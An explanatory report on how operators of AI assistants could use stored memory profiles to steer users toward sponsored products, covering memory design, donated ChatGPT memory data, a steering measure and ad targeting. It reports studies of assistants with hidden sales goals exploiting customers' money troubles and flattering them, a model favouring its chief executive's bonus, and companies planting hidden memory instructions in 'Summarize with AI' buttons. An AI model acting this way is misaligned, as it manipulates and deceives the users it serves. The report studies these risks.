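# How operators of AI assistants can use stored user preferences to steer choices

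## What an AI assistant stores about its user and who controls it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model by itself doesn't keep anything between conversations, so since 2024 the companies behind these assistants have added a feature they call memory, which keeps a lasting record of each user's wants, habits and circumstances. Such a record is a preference profile, or profile for short.

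A profile saves users from repeating themselves. It also gives the company that runs the assistant some influence over their choices, because the company decides how its software writes the profile, which parts reach the model and how the model should use them. If the company earns money from some of the products, it has a reason to steer the advice towards them. How far it can do so depends on how the assistant's memory works.

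### The parties

The user asks the assistant for advice, the developer trains the model, and the operator runs the assistant and sets its instructions. An advertiser may pay the operator to show users a product. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, while an online shop that builds a shopping assistant on somebody else's model is only an operator. New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief on assistants that act for people across several services, raises the question of whether such a system serves the user, the developer or the platform.

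Only the operator can give the model instructions through the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message and which the user normally does not see. The instructions might be to use a certain tone of voice, avoid certain topics or mention the shop's own brand first. Many assistants also include the user's profile in the system prompt.

### From a remark to a recommendation

Take an invented user who wants new headphones and whose profile holds six lines:

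- Spends at most €80 on headphones.
- Commutes by train and wants noise cancelling.
- Returned a Brand X pair because it hurt.
- Likes well-made things.
- Listens to classical music.
- Has a dog.

Each line is there either because the buyer asked for it, by typing something like "remember that I spend at most €80 on headphones", or because the software took it from a conversation about something else. The line about the dog more likely came about the second way. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the system wrote these only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that composes a profile from past chats without any request. The version that OpenAI launched in June 2026 relies on that process. Claude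 saves topics during a conversation and also takes direct requests, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

Users control what they mention and can ask the assistant to remember something, while the operator's software determines what else is stored. Outsiders also try to add entries. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers identified 31 companies that had put hidden instructions into "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes the finding, which is evidence that companies have tried this but not that it led to sales.

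The system stores ordinary text, either as a list of single statements like the six above or as a running summary. A statement in a list stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas the software can revise a summary on its own. In OpenAI's own example, once the trip is over, a line about going to Singapore in July becomes a line about having gone. That edit is useful, but it also means that the wording of a profile may not be the user's and can change without the user doing anything.

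Months later, the buyer opens a new chat and asks which headphones to get. In the simplest design, the model receives the whole profile. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle stored memories, cites system prompts that people had extracted from deployed assistants. These suggest that the assistants usually added a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. Other designs select memories for each question. Google's software passes on only the items most relevant to the question, according to Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026). ChatGPT also determines which stored details are relevant to a response, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. For the headphone question, a fair selection would include the first five lines of the profile and leave out the dog. The operator builds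 the selection software and the user does not see it run, so a biased selection would be hard to notice.

The selected lines then go into the model's input as plain text. Pulipaka and colleagues write the simplest case as

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the set of stored statements, q is the user's question, p is the resulting input and ‖ means that one text follows the other. Adding the operator's own instructions, s, and writing M′ for the lines that survive selection, gives

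p = [s ‖ M′ ‖ q].

The buyer types q and can usually edit M. The operator writes s and sets the rule that turns M into M′. During the conversation, the buyer sees q and the reply, sometimes with a partial list of the reply's sources.

An example that OpenAI published with its June update illustrates how much the added text can change a reply. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT returns a checklist covering several makers. With a record of the user's camera, housing and lights, it recommends one trigger from one maker, down to the stock number. OpenAI chose this example to show off the feature, and the advice looks sound, but it leaves less of the choice to the user than the checklist does. Stored details can also affect a reply before the model writes anything, because ChatGPT may include them in its web searches. The buyer's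 €80 limit could affect which headphones the model reads about.

A stored statement about a user can change a model's answer to a question it has no bearing on, without anybody intending it. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models invented profiles of 4 to 16 statements, paired with questions to which some of the statements were irrelevant. Irrelevant memories distorted the answer in a median of 53% of cases. In a second set, where the user's stored beliefs should have had no effect on an objective answer, the median failure rate was 97%. The researchers had searched for combinations that make models fail, so these are not rates for everyday use.

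### What ChatGPT had stored about 65 people

Operators do not publish their users' profiles, so researchers have to get them from the users. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, requested their copies and donated them. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The team found 2,050 memory entries across 65 of the 80 users and traced each entry to the message that had triggered it.

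In the sample, 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request. The system created the other 96% without being asked. The team identified requests by a rough method, searching the messages for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "save". The terms that the paper lists are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the true share of requests may be higher. But it would have to be many times higher to change the finding that the system created most entries without being asked. That finding does not fit well with OpenAI's later account of saved memories as dependent on strong cues.

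The team first used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to label the entries according to the GDPR's legal definitions. About 28% of entries held personal data, such as a name or a detail of someone's economic situation, and 7% held data from the special categories that the law protects most strictly, which include health, ethnicity and political opinion. CJR mistakenly reported the 28% as the share of sensitive data. A workshop version of the study, by Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), gives the counts as 575 and 151 entries. Of the people with a profile, 54% had at least one special-category entry in it. All these shares are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched those of the human annotators only about three times in four.

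The study's other classification matters more to somebody selling headphones than legal sensitivity does. It counts an entry as a psychological memory if it records a state of mind, and it sorts these states into seven kinds: emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and the understanding of non-literal speech. Of all entries, 52% qualified, and 73% of those recorded a desire, which includes preferences, wishes and goals. That makes 781 entries, or 38% of everything stored, and 63 of the 65 people had at least one. Here GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed 93% of the time. In the headphone buyer's profile, the lines that decide the purchase are the price ceiling, the wish for noise cancelling and the taste for well-made things. All three would plausibly count as desires, although no line in the profile falls clearly into a special category.

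Most entries stayed close to what users had written, though the study's headline figure of 84% somewhat overstates this. It measures how far an entry's words also occur anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The overlap fell to 47% when entries were compared only with the message that triggered them. In a more demanding check, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the full history. It rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries received low ratings because they drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o never saw. Others reflect small assumptions by ChatGPT: one person typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is probably right, but the profile doesn't distinguish it from something the user said. Nor would the profile show whether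 an entry such as "likes well-made things" began as a remark about one pair of boots.

Participants in the study used GPT-4o, and the entries come from the older system of saved memories. OpenAI has since replaced the model and rebuilt the memory, so the percentages describe an earlier version of the product. The new memory relies less on the user's initiative, since dreaming doesn't require a request.

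### What users can see and change in late 2026

Claude's profile is the easiest of the three to read. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic announced that since August 2026 Claude's memory has been kept in short files, one per topic, which users can read, edit or delete. The company states that these files contain everything Claude remembers. Memory is on by default for free and individual paid accounts. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and leaves out a few things, such as government ID numbers and criminal history, even then. The headphone buyer could open the right file, change €80 to €100 and expect Claude to use the new figure in the next conversation.

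Google began rolling out a comparable page for Gemini in November. It groups remembered details under headings such as work, interests and preferences, and users can correct or delete them (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). Officially the page is for adults in the United States with a paid plan, although Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. The page also keeps a history of changes, which gives users a chance to catch an entry whose wording has shifted. A week later Google announced that Gemini users would be able to keep their chat history while opting out of its use for training (McNeal, 2026, *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*). That setting governs what Google may use to train future models, which is separate from what the assistant remembers about a person.

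ChatGPT also shows a summary, but OpenAI warns that it is high-level and may omit details the system can still use. Some users can switch back to the older list of individual entries.

Removing information from an AI assistant's memory can take several steps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant mention a detail less often but does not delete its source. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the entry, the chat it came from and any other copy in files or connected apps. Deleting a conversation with Claude does not delete the memory entries that came from it. To remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, users must delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, according to Google. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that chatbots could sometimes bring back memories after users had deleted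 them, CJR reported.

Users can also have a single conversation without the assistant using their profile. ChatGPT has an unpersonalised temporary chat, and Claude has a switch that turns memory off before the first message. A buyer can use either to get a second answer and compare it with the personalised one.

Users have the least control over which stored lines the model receives for a given reply. ChatGPT users have some influence, because they can mark a source as not relevant and give instructions about which topics to bring up. But they cannot inspect the rule that picks the lines, and OpenAI says the list of sources shown under some replies may leave out factors that shaped the answer. If the buyer checks that the line about Brand X is correct and then gets a recommendation for a Brand X pair, they have no sure way of telling whether the model received that line.

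## What counts as steering through a stored profile

Steering means moving a user from the reference recommendation towards an option that profits the operator. The reference recommendation is what the same assistant would recommend to the same user if the operator had no commercial goal. A commercial goal is an instruction or incentive to favour options that earn the operator money, and a sponsored option is one that earns the operator a payment when the user chooses it. An assistant that recommends a product its operator profits from may be right about the product, so we need to know the reference recommendation to tell whether the operator has influenced the advice.

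An operator steers through a profile when three conditions hold together:

1. The operator gains if the user chooses the option.
2. The assistant recommends the option more often than it would without the commercial goal.
3. The profile makes that difference larger.

The conditions concern how often the assistant recommends something, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. They cover only what the assistant recommends, not whether the user then buys it.

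### Measuring it

Suppose the operator earns a commission on Brand Y headphones, which cost €79, look solid and have weak noise cancelling. The headphone buyer from the previous section asks for a recommendation many times, with and without the profile and with and without the goal. These are invented rates at which the assistant recommends Brand Y:

| | No commercial goal | Commercial goal | Difference |
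|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
| Profile | 20% | 62% | 42 points |

The measure of steering through the profile is

(rate with profile and goal − rate with profile only) − (rate with goal only − rate with neither)

which here gives (62 − 20) − (45 − 25) = 42 − 20 = 22 percentage points. The goal alone adds 20 points, and the profile lets it add 22 more.

This buyer wants noise cancelling, so the profile should make Brand Y less likely, and without the goal it does lower the rate by 5 points. With the goal, the profile raises the rate by 17 points, from 45% to 62%. The measure counts both changes, for a total of 22 points, because comparing only the rates with the goal would leave out the 5-point drop.

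Statisticians call this calculation a difference-in-differences. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, use a similar one to study assistants that exploit what a customer tells them. They compare replies to a customer who writes that money is extremely tight with replies to one who writes that money is not an issue, from assistants with and without a hidden sales goal. They count the replies that use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the operator's option. Their two customer messages have about the same length and form. A full profile and an empty one differ in both, and even irrelevant stored statements can distort answers, so a test could replace the empty profile with one full of irrelevant lines.

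The result can be negative if the profile weakens the goal's effect on the user. Jiang and colleagues found one model that behaved this way towards customers short of money. The result can also be misleadingly small. If the goal alone raises the rate to 95%, the profile can add at most five percentage points, even though the operator is steering nearly everybody. An average over many users can hide steering if profiles make some users easier to sell to and others harder.

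### Related practices

Personalisation is often just helpful. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, give the example of a search for "router", where Amazon may be able to suggest the woodworking tool instead of networking equipment. The drop from 25% to 20% in the table shows this kind of helpful personalisation, in which the profile changes the advice without a commercial goal.

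Ads can also steer buyers without using the profile. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, propose that users should be able to keep their personal data out of ad selection and get generic ads instead. If a generic ad raised the rate for Brand Y by 20 points with or without the profile, the measure would be zero, because the operator would be steering but not through the profile. But the opt-out doesn't guarantee that result, because it covers only the choice of ad. If the model has the profile in its input when it writes the reply, it can still use the buyer's taste for well-made things to argue for whatever the ad promotes.

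The recommendation still meets the definition if it is labelled as sponsored, though the label may make it more acceptable. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, a 2026 paper on recommender systems, suggests that users are more likely to accept commercial content if they can recognise it and it does not override limits they have set, such as the buyer's €80 limit.

Personalised pricing changes what a product costs, whereas steering changes which product the assistant recommends. The Northeastern University page for the project by Hannak and colleagues calls these price discrimination and price steering. An operator can use the same line in a profile for both. If it knows the buyer's limit is €80, it could promote a €79 pair, which can be steering as defined here. It could also raise the price of a €60 pair to €79 for this buyer alone, which is personalised pricing and not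 steering.

Steering promotes a sponsor's product for commercial gain, whereas flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, adapts answers to the user's opinions. One can distinguish them by changing the sponsor and leaving the profile as it is. If the recommendation moves to the new sponsor's product, the commercial goal is the cause. The two can occur together. Jiang and colleagues found that models with a sales goal often flattered customers who admitted to knowing little. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a kind of sycophancy closer to steering, in which a model favours the person it reports to. In one trial, a model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000 and so secure the chief executive a $250,000 bonus.

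### Steering and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups. In the first, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, often because the influence is hidden. In the second, it is trickery that leaves the person with a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or attention on the wrong thing. In the third, it is pressure that falls short of force. Each group has trouble with familiar examples. Nagging, for instance, is neither hidden nor a trick.

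*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper is mainly about systems that learn to manipulate people without their designers wanting it, so it defines an incentive as anything that increases the system's reward in training. In this report's definition of steering, the incentive is the operator's income, and intent, covertness and harm are not required.

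Intent is hard to establish. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, but they admit that nobody agrees on how to measure this. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues for including intent anyway, because it separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Repeated runs with and without the goal can largely make the same distinction, because a model that recommends Brand Y by accident will do so about as often in both cases.

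Carroll and colleagues hold that manipulation probably has to be covert, since someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded. *CogManip* (2026), a later test of language models, includes covertness in its definition of manipulation. But an operator can also steer users openly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers warned some shoppers beforehand that a chatbot would promote certain products, and more than half of those shoppers still chose a promoted product.

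Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that manipulation is always harmful as a process, because it undermines a person's ability to reason, even when it doesn't lead to a bad outcome. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a higher bar. It bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and one disappointing pair of €79 headphones would be unlikely to meet that standard.

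Some steering is also manipulation, for example when an assistant that poses as a neutral adviser talks the buyer out of noise cancelling. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one of negligence, probably fits operators best. For Klenk, manipulators disregard whether their method shows people real reasons to do what the manipulator wants. An operator that keeps whichever wording sells best could meet that description even if nobody plans to deceive customers.

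### Hard cases

**The sponsored option is also the best.** If the assistant recommends Brand Y in 95% of runs with or without the goal, the operator earns its commission and there is no steering. The arrangement may still be objectionable. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users a duty of loyalty, and that a conflict of interest breaches that duty whether or not it causes harm. By that argument, the contract with Brand Y would be objectionable even if it never changed the advice. There is little evidence on how a goal changes advice that already agrees with it, because Jiang and colleagues always set the goal against the model's own recommendation. The assistant might mention fewer drawbacks, which a count of recommendations would not show.

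Suppose Brand Y and Brand Z are equally good and the assistant would recommend each half the time, but a commission raises Brand Y's share to 90%. This is steering, although the buyer loses nothing and only Brand Z's maker is worse off. An economist might not object, because swapping one product for an equally good one may not reduce welfare. *Inflated Recommendations* (2025), a theoretical study of intermediaries, treats maximising welfare as the regulator's aim. The definition includes ties because operators could otherwise easily excuse steering by claiming that the options were equally good. Ties are also hard to study. Jiang and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least 80% of a model's clear answers favoured the same option, so that a shift under the goal would not be mere chance.

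**The operator steers towards something healthier.** If a health insurer's assistant recommends fruit because healthier customers save the insurer money, the advice can count as steering even if every customer benefits. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level and earns nothing extra from it is not steering in this sense. Calling the insurer's advice steering doesn't imply that it is wrong. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) likewise classifies an influence as manipulation or not before judging whether it is wrong, and considers the user's benefit only in the second step. Even then, the benefit doesn't settle the moral question, since few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

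**The user would approve on reflection.** Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. If a buyer has asked in advance to be pushed towards cheaper products, the assistant would do so even without a commercial goal, so that push is part of the reference recommendation. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because successful persuasion can produce it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, shoppers could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. Those the chatbot had persuaded valued their books at least as much as those who had chosen freely. Their satisfaction suggests that the harm was small, but it can't show that the chatbot had no influence.

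**The model favours famous brands even though no brand paid for this.** *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 265 people received €15 to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and kept whatever they didn't spend. They were randomly assigned to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. Each chatbot group spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the customised version, at more than €1 on average. Amazon's user ratings, a rough indicator of quality, did not differ meaningfully between the groups' purchases.

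Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to put best-sellers first, while the chatbots drew attention to well-known brands, which often cost more. The chatbots' wording also contributed. One suggested that someone looking for a black T-shirt might want something "a little more premium".

The ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini were not steering as defined here, because nothing in the experiment gave them a commercial goal. A model may favour famous brands for other reasons, such as how often they appear in its training text. The comparison between the ordinary and the customised ChatGPT, which differ in their instructions, comes closest to a test of steering. But no operator stood to earn anything, and the experiment did not vary a stored profile, so it can't show whether a profile would have made the instruction more effective.

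The shoppers paid more either way, so brand bias is a consumer problem in its own right. An operator can also profit from this bias without creating it or steering anyone. This happens if a famous brand starts paying commission and the assistant keeps recommending it exactly as before.

### Can there be a neutral recommendation?

A critic could object that all of this presupposes neutral advice, which doesn't exist, because any assistant has to mention some product first and describe it in some words. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how somebody presents a choice, argue similarly that a doctor has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate, and that either description influences the patient's choice. Carroll and colleagues face the same difficulty in defining the absence of a recommender system, which could mean random suggestions, the newest items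 first, a competitor's system or no platform at all.

Every assistant influences its users somehow, but that does not morally excuse an operator that influences them for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

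The baseline only has to match the real assistant in everything except the commercial goal. It doesn't have to be neutral. If the model favors famous brands, it does so with or without the goal, so comparing the two cases cancels out that bias. Jiang and colleagues based their study on this comparison. In one of their examples, an airline customer short of money has to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. With no commercial goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 runs. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

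Economists have made similar comparisons outside AI. Chen and Tsai (2024), in *Steering via algorithmic recommendations*, studied products sold by both Amazon and other sellers. When Amazon ran out of stock, the same product from another seller was eight percentage points less likely to appear as a "Frequently Bought Together" recommendation. Deleting a line from a system prompt is a more controlled comparison, since a stockout may also change the price or the delivery time.

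The baseline works less well when it is unclear what removing the assistant's commercial goal would involve. If a shop's assistant can recommend only what the shop sells, removing that goal could mean that it stops favoring the shop's own brand, or that it can recommend competitors' products. The first reading is more practical, but the test then doesn't cover the shop's choice of what to stock.

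A bigger problem arises if the commercial goal has already affected the profile. Suppose the operator's software has changed "wants noise cancelling" to "wants good sound on the train". Removing the goal from the system prompt leaves that line in place. If the altered profile by itself raised the rate for Brand Y from 20% to 42%, the measure would be (62 − 42) − (45 − 25) = 0, even though the profile was steering choices toward Brand Y. The baseline therefore needs both the profile the software would have written without the goal and stored lines selected without it.

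The baseline fails if the developer has trained the goal into the model. This could happen by accident. Wu and Bao warn that if conversations containing sponsored content become training data, the model may keep favouring the sponsors without any instruction. The assistant in the table might then recommend Brand Y 62% of the time with the profile and 45% without it, whatever the system prompt contained, and the measure would again be zero. An older version of the model, or one from another developer, could serve as the baseline, but those models differ in many other ways, so part of any gap between them would be unrelated to money.

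## Why a stored profile gives the operator leverage

An operator that wants to sell more of a sponsor's headphones could simply promote them to everybody. Profiles matter because they let the operator promote the headphones only to the people who will put up with it. The argument has four premises:

1. The operator earns more from some of its users' choices than from others.
2. The profile helps the operator predict how far a given user will move, and which argument will move them.
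3. The user cannot see what the assistant would otherwise have recommended.
4. Leaving is costly, because the profile stays behind.

If all four conditions hold, an operator can make money by giving some users worse advice, and those users will probably stay. An operator may have this incentive without acting on it.

### Two products and two kinds of buyer

Suppose an assistant can recommend one of two products, with these invented figures:

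| | Product A | Product C |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer is better off by | €40 | €15 |
| Operator receives | €5 | €8 |

Without a commercial goal, the assistant would recommend A, so a buyer who gets C instead loses €25. Half the buyers are tolerant and accept a loss of up to €30, perhaps because they don't notice it or find going elsewhere a nuisance. The other half are wary and leave if they lose more than €5, in which case the operator earns nothing.

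Without profiles, the operator cannot tell tolerant buyers from wary ones. Recommending A to everybody earns it €5 per buyer. Recommending C earns €8 from each tolerant buyer but nothing from the wary half, an average of €4 per buyer. The operator therefore does best by recommending A, so the presence of wary buyers protects the tolerant ones from being steered to C.

With profiles that distinguish the two kinds of buyer, the operator can recommend C to the tolerant buyers and A to the wary ones. It then earns (€8 + €5) / 2 = €6.50 per buyer, €1.50 more than without the profiles. The tolerant buyers lose €25 each, or €12.50 averaged over all buyers. Buyers therefore lose more than eight euros for every extra euro the operator earns.

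The profile doesn't have to be very accurate. If a buyer is tolerant with probability p, recommending C earns the operator more on average when 8p > 5, or p > 62.5%. For a buyer the operator knows nothing about, p is 50%, so a few stored lines that raise the estimate by 13 points are enough.

The result depends on the mix of buyers. If 80% were tolerant, the operator would recommend C to everybody even without profiles. Profiles would then help the wary buyers, who would get A instead of leaving. Profiles do harm in the example because there are enough wary buyers that an operator without profiles would recommend A to everybody.

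### The operator earns more from some choices

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. It expanded the ads to the United Kingdom in June, Japan and South Korea in July, and Brazil in early August. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), OpenAI announced that 31 European countries would join the nine existing markets in late August. By the end of that month, the ads were earning $1 billion a year on an annualized basis, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), an economic model of ads and subscriptions on AI platforms.

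Advertisers can now buy these ads in ways tied more closely to what users choose. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) reports that at launch, advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000. In May OpenAI dropped the minimum, opened the system to all US businesses and let them pay per click, at a suggested $3 to $5. In June it added campaigns aimed at conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants.

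The ad appears below ChatGPT's answer with a label. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses it based on the topic and intent of the current conversation, the ad's text, the page it links to and the advertiser's targeting choices. If the user has ad personalisation switched on, the system also uses their wider activity in ChatGPT. When several ads qualify, relevance and the advertisers' bids help decide which comes first. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction.

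News reports disagree about whether past chats and memories affect which ads ChatGPT shows. *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* (Teixeira, 2026) reported that OpenAI had turned on the use of chat history by default in Brazil. A few weeks later, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's memories of earlier chats do not yet affect the choice. Both reports are correct, but they describe different users. Pogorelec names no region, but the description matches a notice that OpenAI emailed to European users in August.

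OpenAI's help page, as it stood in late October, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) together give this picture for people on the Free and Go plans:

| User | What OpenAI may use to choose an ad |
|---|---|
| Outside Europe, personalisation and memory on | Current chat, past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads |
| Outside Europe, personalisation off | Current chat, general location and language |
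| United Kingdom | Past chats only with consent; otherwise current chat, location, time of day and device type |
| European Economic Area and Switzerland | Current chat, location, time of day and device type |
| Anyone in a temporary chat | No ads |

The European Economic Area consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Its row may change, because the help page says only that personalised ads are "not initially available" there, and the privacy policy already lets OpenAI use past chats once a user consents. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the common claim that OpenAI doesn't use past chats for ads is true only for people who have not opted in. The UK row is partly an inference. The same policy covers the UK, but the help page's exception does not mention it, so British users who consent may already get ads based on their past chats.

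The help page does not specify whether personalisation is on by default outside Europe. Teixeira's report from Brazil suggests that it is, as does OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which lists past chats among the things the company matches ads to.

Advertisers can also supply their own data. The technology news site 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT to find out how the targeting works, as Cox reported in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (2026). It used both ads to warn readers that ChatGPT isn't private. The site asked OpenAI, in a box for "context hints", to show the ads to people interested in privacy or current technology.

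Advertisers can also build an audience by uploading email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. OpenAI checks which entries belong to ChatGPT users, and the advertiser can then target those people. A retailer could presumably upload its list of loyalty scheme members. Cox reported that a list needs more than 25,000 entries to be used for targeting, and that a shorter one can only be used to exclude people. In a reply quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), OpenAI said the minimum is 25,000 matched users, which is stricter, and that advertisers cannot see who matched or pick out individuals.

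The advertiser therefore can't single out one headphone buyer. OpenAI's system still chooses an ad for each user separately, and it can combine the advertiser's list with the conversation and, if the settings allow, the profile. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examined who sees the ads in practice.

Other companies differ in how far they connect conversations with advertising. Google uses both the user's query and the generated answer to choose ads for AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. Microsoft has ad formats made for its assistant Copilot and uses signals from the conversation to make ads more relevant. Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps. Ji and colleagues take these descriptions from the companies. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that Claude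 would remain free of ads.

A shop that runs its own assistant has a commercial interest in nearly every recommendation, even without advertisers, because it usually earns more on some products than on others.

OpenAI would object that it earns money from ads, not from answers. It promises on its help page that "Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers". The ads run on separate systems from the chat model, advertisers cannot change or rank what ChatGPT writes, and by default the model cannot see which ads the user gets. Cox tested who sees an ad, not what the answer above it contains, so the results do not contradict any of this.

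For ChatGPT's answers, that objection stands until somebody finds evidence against it. But the promise doesn't cover the ad itself, which is a sponsored option that OpenAI may have chosen using the profile. The answer can also affect the ad, because OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" among the signals it may use. An answer about comfort may attract different bidders from one about price. OpenAI therefore has some reason to prefer answers that sell more advertising, even if no advertiser influences them. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness and puts user trust ahead of revenue, but outsiders would find this hard to check.

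### The profile predicts who will go along

An operator needs to know which argument will work on a user and how much worse an option that user will accept. A profile is an obvious place to find the argument. In the study of donated ChatGPT data by Dash, Wu and colleagues, 38% of all stored entries recorded a desire. An entry such as "likes well-made things" suggests a sales pitch for solid-looking headphones. This use of personal information has some experimental support. Jiang and colleagues found that assistants with a hidden sales goal used a customer's shortage of money as a reason to take the operator's option, although the assistants learned of it from the conversation, not from a stored profile.

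A list of likes is less useful for judging how much a user will accept. Some entries give hints. The headphone buyer returned a Brand X pair because it hurt, which suggests that they act on disappointment. Records of behaviour would help more, and OpenAI collects some for its ads. Advertisers can install code that reports what people do on their websites after clicking an ad, and OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says the company may also receive purchase information from advertisers. A company could use such data to learn which kinds of users buy after which kinds of messages. OpenAI's ad system already selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". An operator could apply similar predictions to the advice itself, but this is an inference, and OpenAI does not describe doing it.

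Predicting what a user will buy is different from predicting whether an ad will influence them. If the profile shows that someone is about to buy headphones, an ad for headphones will look successful even though the person would have bought a pair anyway. To measure influence, the operator has to withhold the ad from some similar users and compare how often each group buys. A company with a billion users could easily run that experiment.

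The conversation may also contain everything the operator needs. OpenAI tells European advertisers that people who come to ChatGPT explain their wants, priorities and constraints. It was willing to launch there without personalised ads, so it evidently thinks ads based on the current chat alone are worth selling. If a buyer has just typed that they want noise cancelling for under €80, a stored copy of that remark adds nothing.

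This second objection is more convincing about what people want than about how they behave. Few people say in a chat that they never compare prices, but months of conversations may reveal it. In the two-product example, the operator only needs to go from 50% certain to just over 62.5%.

### The user cannot see the comparison

To notice steering, a buyer would have to know what the assistant would have recommended without the commercial goal. ChatGPT users can open a menu on an ad to learn why they are seeing it, but an ordinary recommendation comes with at most a partial list of sources and no information about the options that weren't recommended.

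Buyers can easily get a second opinion from reviews, a rival assistant or the same assistant with its memory off, and wary buyers probably do. However, a single comparison reveals very little about steering, because an assistant's answers vary anyway. In the previous section's invented example, the steering assistant recommended Brand Y 62% of the time with the profile and 45% without it. If a buyer asks once each way, exactly one of the two answers will name Brand Y in 51% of cases. For the assistant with no commercial goal, with rates of 20% and 25%, that happens in 35% of cases. Two different answers are therefore only weak evidence of steering. A researcher can get stronger evidence by repeating the question a hundred times, but hardly anybody shopping for headphones will do that.

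A rival assistant has the further drawback that it lacks the profile, so its advice may differ for innocent reasons.

Someone who buys headphones with weak noise cancelling will notice on the first train journey, and may trust the assistant less next time. People who buy insurance or vitamins may never find out how good their choice was, so steering is hardest to detect for products like these. Even the disappointed headphone buyer learns only that Brand Y was a poor choice, and could put it down to an honest mistake by the assistant.

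Seeing the commercial goal would not fully protect users, since most of the shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* chose a promoted product despite a warning.

### Leaving is costly because the profile stays behind

An assistant that has learned a user's budget, camera equipment and dietary restrictions gives better answers than a new one that has to ask. Switching means losing that advantage, at least for a while, so the user may tolerate worse advice to keep it.

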